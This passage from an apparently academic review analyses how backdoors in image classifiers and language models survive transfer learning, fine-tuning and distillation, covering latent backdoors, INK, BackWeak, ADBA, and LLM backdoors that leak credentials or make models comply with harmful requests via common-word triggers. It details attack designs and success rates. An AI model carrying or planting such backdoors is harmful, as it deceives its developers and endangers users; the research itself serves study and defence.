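At this point the backdoor does nothing, since the teacher has no output for the employee. It becomes live when the company adds the employee as a class and trains the new last layer on clean photographs. To see why, write the student as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the part copied from the teacher up to the chosen layer and $g$ is everything after it. If $x'$ is a triggered image and $x_*$ is a photograph of the employee, then

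$$h(x')=h(x_*)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(h(x'))=g(h(x_*))\quad\text{for every } g .$$

No matter how the company trains $g$, $g$ can't separate two images that reach it as the same list of numbers. The trigger works more reliably as the student gets better at recognising the employee. In practice the activations match only approximately, so a later layer could in principle learn to distinguish them, but training on clean photographs doesn't teach it to.

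Like latent backdoors, entangled watermarks make triggered inputs resemble a target class inside the network. A model fine-tuned from a backdoored teacher inherits this resemblance in the teacher's weights, whereas a stolen copy of a watermarked model has to learn it from the original model's outputs.

### Four tasks and their success rates

Yao and colleagues tested four pairs of tasks. The attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target class, none of which the student trained on. In a harder version, the attacker had only one image.

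| Teacher's task | Student's task | Layers kept | ASR | ASR, one target image | Student accuracy: infected teacher, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3%, 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6%, 84.7% |
| Faces | Faces of 65 other people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8%, 97.4% |
| Faces | Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8%, 90.4% |

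The triggered test images came from outside the student's task. In the first row, they were digits from 0 to 4, which the student can only label as 5 to 9. If the student spread its answers evenly, about a fifth of these images would get the target label even without a trigger, so the 46.6% success rate with a single target image is less impressive than it looks. The main results don't depend on this choice of images, because Yao and colleagues got matching success rates when they added the trigger to the student's own test images.

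On three of the tasks, students of the backdoored teacher are about as accurate as students of a clean one, but on faces the error rate more than triples, from 2.6% to 8.2%. The paper nevertheless describes the students' accuracy as comparable. A company would notice the higher error rate only if it had also trained a student from a clean teacher.

The attack also worked when the target images came from a different source than the student's data. The ASR was 100% on US traffic signs with smartphone pictures of stop signs, and 90.8% with iris images cropped from five photographs found online. An attacker who doesn't know which class will matter can plant several backdoors at once. On politicians' faces, the ASR stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and was 60% for nine.

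### Which layers have to stay

The attacker wants to use an early layer, since a user is less likely to retrain it. But the earliest layer that worked well was the last convolutional layer for traffic signs and the first fully connected layer for the other tasks. Yao and colleagues explain that early layers have so many activations that the matching often fails to converge. Their structure is probably an obstacle too, because a neuron in an early convolutional layer responds only to a small patch of the image, so a trigger in the corner can't affect neurons that respond to other patches.

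The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor planted in layer 14 of the 16-layer face model dropped to 0% as soon as the user retrained any earlier layer. The other defences were much less useful. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, can't test the teacher for a backdoor whose target class the teacher doesn't have, and on the student it produced a pattern very unlike the real trigger. Pruning didn't lower the ASR until it had removed a quarter of the neurons, and it eventually reduced accuracy to below 11.5%. Blurring the images enough to push the ASR below 20% cut accuracy to less than 65%.

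Retraining more layers may also cause overfitting if the user has little data. In the face experiment, accuracy fell as the user retrained more of the network.

A latent backdoor can disappear during fine-tuning even when it is tied to features the new task needs. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, retested the latent backdoor on a network that sorts aerial photographs into 45 classes, and let the user retrain every layer. The student had good features for the target class and reached 92.46% accuracy, but its attack success rate (ASR) was only 2.26%, about what guessing among 45 classes would give.

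Recognising an employee requires features that respond to the employee's face, but those features do not need to respond to a coloured square. If the early layers can change, training on the employee's photographs changes the activations those photographs produce. Nothing in the data makes the activations for triggered images change in the same way, so the match that the attacker arranged is lost. The backdoor survives if the user keeps the exact weights, but may not if the user keeps only the ability to recognise the class.

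### Image encoders that the user retrains completely

*Poison-then-Hide* also presents an attack that survives retraining of the whole network. The attacker chooses a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models, then trains the encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into features) on the backdoor together with the user's likely task. Before release, the attacker suppresses the planted response. On the aerial photographs, the ASR of a ResNet-50 network rose from 0.01% at release to 87.05% after clean fine-tuning. For CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, it rose from 6.11% to 60.41%.

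Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives partly because the encoder learns it in the same features as the ordinary task. To test this, they saved versions of the ResNet-50 encoder at different stages of poisoning. All had a high ASR, but their accuracy on the ordinary task varied. The more accurate versions tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since an older attack reached 68% on the ordinary task but had an ASR of only 12.3% after fine-tuning. Fixed trigger patterns also mostly failed, even with the same joint training.

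The correlation is weak evidence for shared features. The more accurate versions had also trained longer on the backdoor, which may have strengthened it without noticeably raising the attack success rate, since that was already near 100%.

In the first of two further experiments that test the idea more directly, the attacker prepared a network on photographs of house numbers. Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the trigger switched an image to the target class. The success rate was 45.22% when the user fine-tuned and tested on house numbers, but 0.04% when the user did both on MNIST's handwritten digits, where accuracy was 99.39%. When the models fine-tuned on house numbers were tested on handwritten digits without further training, the success rate was 1.07%, even though they still classified 89.18% of the digits correctly. The weights were the same as in the house-number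 test and the features still worked for the task, so the trigger's effect must depend on the kind of image around it.

In the second experiment, the user's clean data included some of the images that the attacker had poisoned, but without the trigger and with their correct labels. The ASR fell from 99.65% with none of these images to zero with all 919. Clean images can therefore erase a backdoor without showing its trigger, which suggests that they do share features with triggered ones.

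### Language models after further training

Fine-tuning a language model on clean data usually weakens a backdoor but doesn't remove it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that leaks its hidden instructions when its input reaches a certain length. Fine-tuning the model on news classification, an unrelated task, reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of that of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task.

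In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that fix software problems by running commands. The trigger makes the model issue a command that leaks credentials. A developer then fine-tunes the model on clean examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving tasks. The researchers also made a version of each backdoor designed to survive this training.

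| Model size (parameters) | Standard backdoor: ASR after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor: ASR after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The standard backdoors all had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before the developer's training. Fine-tuning cut these rates by more than half, and reinforcement learning then changed them by only one or two points. Those small changes mean little because each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs. Planting the backdoor also reduced the share of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared this model with the clean original would probably reject it.

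Zhan and colleagues explain why a backdoor survives fine-tuning with a one-step approximation similar to the one used earlier for removal attacks. A small step of clean training strengthens the backdoor if its gradient has a positive overlap with the clean task's gradient, and weakens it if the overlap is negative. The overlap was negative for the standard backdoors at all three sizes, and hardening made it positive. A low starting loss also helps, because the backdoor's loss can then rise further before the backdoor fails.

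The starting loss affects how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning, even when differences in that loss are too small to appear in the ASR beforehand. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss implies that the standard backdoor already gave the planted response with a probability of about 99.998% on the attacker's triggered data. Hardening reduced the remaining chance of failure by a factor of about 30. When the researchers varied the starting loss and held the gradient measure roughly constant, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. It also generally rose with the gradient measure when the starting loss stayed roughly constant.

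But these two quantities don't predict survival across models. The hardened 30-billion-parameter model scored higher on both than the 7-billion-parameter one but kept half as much of its backdoor. One reason may be that the approximation describes a single step, while the developer takes 3,000. *BadCLIP++* (2026) has the same limit because it derives a bound under which one clean step with aligned gradients and a small learning rate doesn't reduce the ASR.

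Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared two triggers by the cosine similarity between backdoor and clean gradients, measured at the last layer's activations. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate stayed at 100% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.60 but fell from 100% to 70% for the one with 0.20. The backdoor with the higher similarity persisted better, which supports the gradient account, but under that account a positive similarity should have strengthened both backdoors. The measure covers only part of the network, and the two triggers may differ in other ways.

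### When separation preserves a backdoor

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning because it is separate from the ordinary task. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) points out that clean data don't activate neurons devoted to the trigger, so the gradients for those neurons are close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changes them. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) adds that fine-tuning changes little when a model already predicts the labels well. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that models often stay in a "backdoor region" during plain fine-tuning, and proposes pushing the weights further from their starting values.

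The linear student from earlier shows how this differs from distillation. Training for time $t$ moves its weights a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the way to their target along a direction in which the data have second moment $\lambda$. If a developer starts from backdoored weights and trains towards clean ones, a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ of the backdoor remains along that direction.

Here are the two invented teachers again, with the same data and the same training time, $t=10$:

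| How the teacher computes its response to three trigger words | Share a clean student acquires by distillation | Share left after clean fine-tuning of the teacher itself |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a third of the response for each word | 70% | 30% |
| Uses a separate feature for all three together | 1% | 99% |

In this model, clean fine-tuning erases the same features that carry a backdoor through distillation. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, a condition neural networks don't meet. In the linear model, strong convexity means $\lambda$ is above some positive minimum in every direction, so the remaining share always shrinks towards zero.

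Survival through fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that backdoor and clean features are entangled, unless the experiment also examines the features. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) examined them. When 10% of the training data contained the trigger, the backdoor's features were clearly separate from the clean ones, and retraining only the last layer removed the backdoor. At 1%, the features were tangled together and the same treatment failed. Based on trigger frequency alone, one would expect the rarer trigger to be easier to remove. The result fits the latent backdoor, where a new last layer can't separate images that share the same frozen features.

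## How do backdoors in image classifiers survive distillation?

A student trained by distillation starts from its own weights, so unlike a fine-tuned model it receives none of the teacher's layers. It can learn a backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on the student's training images, which rarely contain the trigger. Attackers have tried to overcome this by searching for a trigger that works on students, choosing a trigger that ordinary photographs already contain, and changing how the teacher learns the backdoor.

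### A trigger tuned against a simulated student

Ge and colleagues published the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA) in 2021. The attacker can't see the student that a victim will train later, so the attacker trains a stand-in. This simulated student imitates the teacher on ordinary images, and the attacker adjusts the trigger until both networks respond to it. Leaving out the limits on the trigger's size, the search has roughly the form

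$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_T(x+\delta),\,y_t)+\ell(f_S(x+\delta),\,y_t)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern added to an image $x$, $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the teacher and the simulated student, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $y_t$.

In a standard attack, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and whether students respond to it depends on chance. Under the gradient approximation used earlier, a student inherits only the part of the teacher's response that ordinary images cover. A trigger chosen in advance may fall almost entirely outside that part, but an attacker who searches many patterns can find one that falls partly inside it.

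The simulation is useful only if the stand-in resembles the real student. Wang and Zhao (2025) point out in *BackWeak* that ADBA assumed the attacker and the victim had the same dataset. This assumption is realistic if the victim distils on a well-known public dataset, but not if the victim uses private photographs.

These results come from later papers that retested ADBA, not from Ge and colleagues' experiments. Wang and Zhao wrote their own version because the original code wasn't public, and they gave the attacker and the victim separate halves of the data. They distilled a ResNet-34 teacher into three smaller architectures, using three kinds of distillation for each. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities in response-based distillation, its internal activations in feature-based distillation, and relationships between examples or classes in relation-based distillation.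 The attack success rate in the nine resulting students was 90% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 54% to 96% on ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

These students were distilled from teachers that were much less accurate than clean ones, so few users would choose them. The backdoored teacher's accuracy was 73.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.63% for a clean teacher, and 27.34% on ImageNet-50, compared with 74.09%. Part of this loss may be due to the retest, which limited the trigger to about a third of the strength of the faintest one that Ge and colleagues had tried.

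In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a modified ADBA as a baseline for backdoors that appear only in the student. With response-based distillation on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 92.87% in a MobileNet-V2 student and 81.02% in a ShuffleNet-V2, but only 30.58% in an EfficientViT, whose architecture differs substantially from the teacher's. No student on their ImageNet subset exceeded 46%. The modification may have weakened the attack, but the variation between students is consistent with the concern that a stand-in student is a poor guide to how the attack will work on some architectures.

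### An ordinary image property as the trigger

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, avoid the need for a simulated student by using a trigger that is already in the victim's data. Their trigger is high variance in an image's grey levels. For an image with $n$ pixels, grey levels $g_j$ and average grey level $\bar g$, the variance is

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2 .$$

Variance is low in an image of a foggy landscape and high in one of a black cat on snow. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker corrupts the teacher's training labels so that the teacher learns to assign any image whose variance exceeds some threshold to the target class. In most of the experiments, only about 1% of images exceeded the threshold.

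The user then distils this teacher on a trusted dataset that the attacker has never touched. Some of the trusted photographs also have variance above the threshold, so the teacher gives them the target label regardless of their content. If 1% of 50,000 training images exceed the threshold, the student receives about 500 wrong labels, all on images that contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues call such a teacher a "poisoned labeler". To use the backdoor later, the attacker raises an image's contrast until its variance passes the threshold.

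In a second version, the attacker leaves all the training labels correct but alters images so that high variance predicts the target class better than the objects in the picture do.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in the teacher and in students from four settings. In the last setting, the student learned a similar task, which for CIFAR-10 was classifying a nine-class dataset.

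| Images and version | Teacher | Same architecture and data | Different architecture | Different data | Similar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 98.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Traffic signs, wrong labels | 96.2% | 85.3% | 100% | not reported | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs, correct labels | 98.5% | 96.0% | 95.2% | not reported | 94.4% |

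Four older attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79% to 99% in their teachers but at most 3.5% in any student. According to the abstract, INK keeps an ASR above 98% after distillation. The wrong-label version stayed above 98% in every setting except one, where it fell to 85.3%, but the correct-label version exceeded 98% in only one of its seven settings. The 85.3% result is odd because that student had the same architecture and data as its teacher, so it should have been the easiest to infect. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know whether this is due to chance.

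The different dataset was CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with others, so it's a mild test of new data. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that variance has a similar distribution in all datasets. The proof assumes that an image's pixels are independent draws from one normal distribution. If that were true, nearly all 32 × 32 images would have variances within about 10% of the average, and no distinct group of high-contrast images could serve as a trigger. The attack only requires that most datasets contain some high-contrast images.

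This design has a weakness that the others lack, because the teacher makes its mistakes on the user's own images. A user with correct labels could examine the images the teacher misclassifies and might notice that many have unusually high contrast. Liu and colleagues accept that a defender could filter out images with extreme values of common statistics, but argue that an attacker could pick a property nobody thinks to check.

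### A faint trigger and gentle fine-tuning

In Wang and Zhao's BackWeak attack, the attacker starts with a clean teacher and looks for a barely visible pattern that makes the target class slightly more likely but rarely changes the teacher's answer. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher in very small steps to respond to this pattern. The attack uses neither a simulated student nor a trigger found in the victim's data.

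The small steps are meant to keep the backdoor tied to the ordinary task. Wang and Zhao suggest that a teacher trained in large steps quickly learns a separate response to the trigger, which leaves its outputs on ordinary images unchanged. Small steps should gradually adapt the teacher's existing features, which also slightly shifts its probabilities on ordinary images. A student that imitates those probabilities could then learn the response to the trigger without seeing the trigger.

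On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 89% in eight of the nine students distilled from a ResNet-34 teacher. The exception was a ShuffleNet-V2 trained with relation-based distillation, at 60.77%. ShuffleNet-V2 also had the lowest ASR with two other teachers, at 53.50% for VGG-16 and 57.18% for RegNet. On ImageNet-50, the kind of distillation mattered more. The ASR was 92% to 99% in students trained to match the teacher's internal activations, and 70% to 81% in those trained to match only its output probabilities.

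The attack success rate (ASR) in response-based distillation depended heavily on the user's settings. The ASR was 18.51% when the teacher's answers had a weight of 0.1 in the student's loss and the true labels had the rest. It rose to 86.14% at a weight of 0.3 and 99.49% at 0.9. The ASR also rose with temperature, from 21.09% at the normal temperature of 1 to 96.00% at 3, and stayed at about 97% from 5 to 9.

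The jump between temperatures of 1 and 3 suggests that the backdoor passes mainly through the probabilities of classes that the teacher considers unlikely, because a higher temperature gives those classes more weight. Students trained on CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10 were less accurate but had an even higher ASR. The two datasets overlap, so this result is limited evidence of how the backdoor transfers through unfamiliar data.

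Some results look unstable. On ImageNet-50 with response-based distillation, the attack success rate fell from 72.61% to 42.80%, then rose to 67.38%, as the limit on the trigger's visibility increased. Wang and Zhao explain the drop by arguing that a more visible trigger separates more easily from ordinary features, but this doesn't explain why the rate rose again.

### Would a clean student respond to the trigger?

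Wang and Zhao also raise a serious objection to attacks that tune the trigger. Even normally trained image classifiers have weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can make a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. Such patterns often work on networks other than the one used to find them.

ADBA's trigger search can succeed by finding a pattern $\delta$ that exploits a weakness shared by all networks trained on the task. Such a pattern lowers the simulated student's loss just as well as one that activates something the student inherited from the teacher. The victim's student may have the same weakness, and it would then give the target label to triggered images without having inherited anything from the teacher.

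The conditional gap, ASR minus false trigger rate (FTR), doesn't detect this. A clean student that an adversarial pattern fools 95% of the time, and that otherwise chooses the target class by mistake 1% of the time, has a gap of 94 points. To measure inheritance, a researcher has to distil a second student from a clean teacher, show it the same triggered images, and compare the two students:

$$\text{inherited effect}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student of backdoored teacher}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student of clean teacher}} .$$

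Wang and Zhao ran this control for both ADBA and BackWeak, with ResNet-34 teachers and triggers limited to about the same strength. The table shows their results, averaged over the nine students in each experiment.

| Images and attack | ASR: students of clean teacher | ASR: students of backdoored teacher | Accuracy: students of clean teacher | Accuracy: students of backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
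| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 94.3% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 3.9% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 1.0% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 2.9% | 87.1% | 73.6% | 72.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked slightly better on students of a clean teacher than on students of the backdoored one. Its average attack success rate of 92.7% is therefore no evidence that a backdoor survived distillation. BackWeak has the same average rate, but nearly all of it disappears when the teacher is clean.

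ADBA seems to do better on ImageNet-50, where its trigger hardly affects clean students, but the low accuracy points to a different problem. Wang and Zhao report that, with response-based and feature-based distillation, the trigger raised the share of images that students assigned to the target class by only 9 to 18 points. These students must already have assigned roughly 40% to 90% of untriggered images to that class. They inherited a strong bias towards the target class, but little behaviour that depended on the trigger. A convincing result needs both a large inherited trigger effect and a low FTR.

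The test of ADBA is limited because it used a reimplementation by researchers who propose a rival attack, and because the faint trigger may have made ADBA harder to train. A stronger trigger would probably not make the CIFAR-10 result any better for ADBA, though, because it should fool clean students at least as easily.

Wang and Zhao also weakened ADBA's trigger until it had no effect on a clean teacher. At that setting, the backdoored teacher's ASR was only 8.09%, and the students' ASR fell to between 7% and 19%. Wang and Zhao take the students' low ASR as proof that the attack depends on an adversarial pattern. But ADBA had failed to plant the weak trigger in the teacher, so the students had hardly any backdoor to inherit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a backdoor would survive distillation.

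Other papers leave the question more open. Chen and colleagues list an ASR of 0% for benign models, but this can't be the result of the control, because their method starts by searching for a pattern that a clean teacher and its clean student both assign to the target class. The same pattern should therefore fool many clean students. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version of the attack, and its ASR in students exceeded 50% only with triggers that also raised a clean teacher's rate of choosing the target class by at least 88 percentage points.

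*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses a universal adversarial perturbation as a watermark against model extraction. The owner replaces the last layer of an existing classifier with a layer whose outputs are meant to plant the watermark in any copy. Copies of the protected models gave the target label to 57% to 92% of triggered images, compared with less than 2% for copies of unprotected models. The paper doesn't state which trigger was used to test the copies of unprotected models, and the comparison is a convincing control only if both groups were tested with the same one.

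When the thief of a CIFAR-10 model used the victim's architecture, the HoneypotNet trigger worked on 59.35% of images, compared with 97.16% when the thief used VGG16. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to VGG16's lower robustness. If low robustness contributes to the result, an owner could mistake a less robust but unrelated network for a copy. The owner's tests on unrelated networks should therefore cover several architectures.

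Liu and colleagues report no clean-teacher control for INK. The objection is weaker here because nobody optimised the trigger to fool a network. Extra contrast might cause a clean student to misclassify images, but is unlikely to make it predict one particular class 99% of the time. The control would still be easy to run.

BackWeak passed the control with its other teachers as well. The trigger's ASR was 3% to 4% in students of a clean VGG-16 and 6% to 13% in students of a clean RegNet. Wang and Zhao also tested a plain white square in place of the optimised pattern. The square raised a clean ResNet-34's rate of choosing the target class by only 0.59 points. After the same gentle fine-tuning, it had an ASR of 98.50% in the teacher and 75% to 91% in three MobileNet-V2 students. This is the best evidence that distillation can transfer a real backdoor between image classifiers, because the white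 square has almost no effect on a clean network. The standard watermark on MNIST described earlier also used a white square, but that watermark almost completely disappeared in the copy.

Cleaning the ResNet-34 teacher before distillation cut BackWeak's ASR in the student from 97.51% to 3.34%, about the rate for a student of a clean teacher, although the student lost four points of accuracy. This kind of defence repairs a network's weights, so it can't be expected to stop a pattern that fools even networks without a backdoor. An attack like ADBA may therefore look resistant to cleaning because there was no backdoor to remove.

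### Frequency in INK, shared features in BackWeak

INK fits the explanation based on trigger frequency, because its trigger occurs in the student's data and the teacher gives the planted answer each time. De Muri and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, using composite triggers made of several words. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation (2025)* shows that the teacher doesn't need to have a backdoor. The attacker instead adds images containing the trigger to the distillation data and manipulates them so that a clean teacher gives them the target label. The student learned the backdoor even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

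These results show that frequent triggers with the planted answer are enough to transfer a backdoor, but INK may also work for other reasons. Liu and colleagues don't report removing the high-variance images from the student's data to test whether the backdoor disappears. An image classifier is likely to represent contrast anyway, so a student might learn part of the response from images below the threshold.

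Trigger frequency can't explain BackWeak, because the student's images don't contain the planted pattern. The clearest evidence comes from varying the step size in the teacher's fine-tuning. With the largest steps, the ASR was 100% in the teacher and 3.64% in a student trained by response-based distillation. With much smaller steps, it was 99.87% in the teacher and 97.43% in the student. The trigger, the kind of distillation, and the student's training images and architecture were the same in both cases. The two teachers responded almost equally well to the trigger, so the difference must lie in how they computed that response and how it affected their outputs on ordinary images.

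Shared features could plausibly explain that difference. The teacher trained in small steps was also less accurate on ordinary images (87.17% compared with 91.17%), as one would expect if the backdoor had altered features that the ordinary task uses. On ImageNet-50, allowing a trigger closer to the target class also raised a response-based student's ASR by 46 points, from 42.80% to 88.77%, while the trigger's success on a clean teacher rose by only 15 points. But Wang and Zhao didn't measure whether triggered and ordinary images produced overlapping activations or gradients in the two teachers, so the mechanism remains an inference from these results.

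Both designs are consistent with the linear student described earlier, which learns a planted response only through features that the distillation data activate. INK's trigger is a property that varies in ordinary photographs. BackWeak uses an unfamiliar pattern, but appears to make the teacher respond to it through features that ordinary photographs already activate. Someone searching the distillation data might find images with INK's trigger, but would find none with BackWeak's.

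## Does trigger frequency explain which language-model backdoors survive?

Language-model triggers usually consist of words, so researchers can count how often a trigger occurs in a student's training data. De Muri and colleagues used such counts to explain why most language-model backdoors disappear during distillation, and designed one that survives. Their results support this explanation, but the frequency of the trigger's individual words seems to matter more than the frequency of the whole trigger.

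### Six backdoors that students lose

De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, comply with harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored teacher model into a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters, which learned to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They then sent each model 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only the top grade counted as harmful.

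| Trigger | Teacher: FTR, ASR | Student: FTR, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word at a random position | 2.7%, 23.3% | 3.0%, 0.7% |
| Any one of several words or phrases | 5.0%, 10.3% | 4.3%, 4.3% |
| Several words together | 5.3%, 36.7% | 4.3%, 3.7% |
| A fixed phrase | 4.7%, 21.0% | 3.7%, 5.7% |
| A topic | 3.3%, 19.3% | 2.0%, 5.0% |
| One word at the end of the prompt | 12.7%, 93.3% | 1.3%, 2.0% |

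No student has an attack success rate (ASR) above 5.7% or a conditional gap above 3 points. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, which appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but the student then learns almost nothing about the trigger.

Five of these six backdoors were weak even in the teacher, so the student had little to inherit. In the last row, which is the most demanding test, the ASR fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

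The planted behaviour may also have contributed to the failures. Alpaca's instructions are mostly harmless, so a model would usually help anyway and give much the same answer with or without the trigger. Even a common trigger might not have transferred under these conditions. De Muri and colleagues didn't test the six triggers with a behaviour that would show on harmless requests.

### An earlier attack on text classifiers

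Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, had already found a similar loss in text classifiers. When they distilled a product-review classifier, the ASR of ordinary triggers dropped from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. To solve this, they searched for triggers that worked on both the teacher and a simulated student, as the ADBA attack does for image classifiers.

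They tested these triggers on five tasks, including judging sentiment and detecting fake news, with nine student models per task. Attack success rates ranged from 60% to 99.8%. The abstract claims transfer of over 80%, which holds for 29 of the 45 results.

These rates don't show how much the students inherited. The search is limited to words that occur only in training texts of the target class. A classifier can learn to associate such words with that class from correctly labelled data, without any backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that their triggers still work when the teacher is clean, as ADBA's trigger also did on CIFAR-10.

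### A trigger built from common words

De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words by how often they occur in the student's data. They assume the attacker can guess which public dataset a user will distil on. The attacker picks several words that are common in that dataset but rarely appear together, and trains the teacher to give the planted response when a prompt contains all of them. The three words chosen for Alpaca occur 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 times, but only 128 instructions contain all three.

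The idea is that a single trigger word makes the planted response slightly more likely, too little to change what the teacher usually writes. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the planted behaviour is answering in French, and the teacher's log-odds of doing so depend on the number $m$ of trigger words in the prompt:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-9+4m .$$

| Trigger words in the prompt | Probability of a French answer |
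|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 95% |

One trigger word makes French about 54 times as likely, yet the teacher still answers in English more than 99% of the time. A user who reads the answers will probably see nothing unusual. But a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn that each trigger word adds 4 to the log-odds of French. It can then acquire the backdoor without seeing the full trigger, as the additive teacher's student did in the linear example.

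Common words give the student many chances to learn these effects. Up to a quarter of Alpaca's instructions contain at least one of the three words, whereas only 0.25% contain the full trigger.

### Transfer to other datasets

De Muri and colleagues planted two behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French. In the main experiments, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and the student a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They tested the French backdoor on 500 real user prompts. The table shows how well the trigger chosen for Alpaca worked when students trained on Alpaca or on three other datasets.

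| Student's training data | Occurrences of the three trigger words | Prompts with all three | French: FTR, ASR | Unsafe answers: FTR, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000 instructions) | 4,585; 5,425; 3,792 | 128 | 1.9%, 62.8% | 1.9%, 23.9% |
| CodeAlpaca (20,000 programming tasks) | 2,030; 4,400; 161 | 3 | 1.9%, 50.2% | 2.3%, 8.9% |
| ShareGPT (50,000 chatbot conversations) | 3,381; 1,588; 594 | 39 | 3.5%, 13.4% | 2.2%, 7.8% |
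| OpenMathInstruct-2 (25,000 maths problems) | 433; 1,889; 7 | 0 | 0.2%, 10.6% | 15.8%, 24.0% |

The full trigger's frequency doesn't explain the French results. It occurs in 39 of the ShareGPT conversations and only 3 of the programming tasks, yet the backdoor transferred far better through the programming tasks. De Muri and colleagues also chose separate triggers for ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca. Neither occurs in full in the dataset it was chosen for, but both transferred unsafe behaviour when the student trained on that dataset.

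The frequency of the trigger's component words fits the results better, though not perfectly. Relative to dataset size, the three words are about three times as common in CodeAlpaca as in ShareGPT. But their total counts are similar, about 6,600 and 5,600, and the students made two passes through either dataset. Something besides the word counts must have contributed to the difference between 50.2% and 13.4%.

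For unsafe answers, the ASR alone is misleading. The student trained on maths has almost the same ASR as the one trained on Alpaca, but its conditional gap is only 8 points, compared with 22 for the Alpaca student. A student of a clean teacher also answers about 20% of harmful requests after training on the maths problems, so most of the maths student's 24.0% ASR is not due to the backdoor.

An attacker who can't predict the dataset can combine trigger words from several datasets. With words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the ASR for unsafe answers rose from 7.8% to 59.9% in a student trained on ShareGPT, with a false trigger rate (FTR) of 6.4%. However, the test prompts contained every word in the attacker's pool, so the longer trigger may explain part of the increase.

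Adding words can also weaken the backdoor. When the pool covered all four datasets, the French ASR fell to 12.9% in the student trained on Alpaca. It was only 0.8% in the student trained on maths, even though the pool now included words chosen for being common in maths problems.

### Backdoor transfer or weak refusals?

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with other model families. The teachers gave the planted response to 83% to 98% of triggered prompts and to fewer than 5% of prompts without the trigger. The table shows the students' results.

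| Teacher and student | Unsafe answers: FTR, ASR | Conditional gap | French: FTR, ASR | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3%, 63.3% | 18.0 points | 1.7%, 49.7% | 48.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1%, 25.3% | 20.2 points | 1.9%, 62.8% | 60.9 points |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1%, 20.7% | −0.4 points | 3.3%, 68.6% | 65.3 points |

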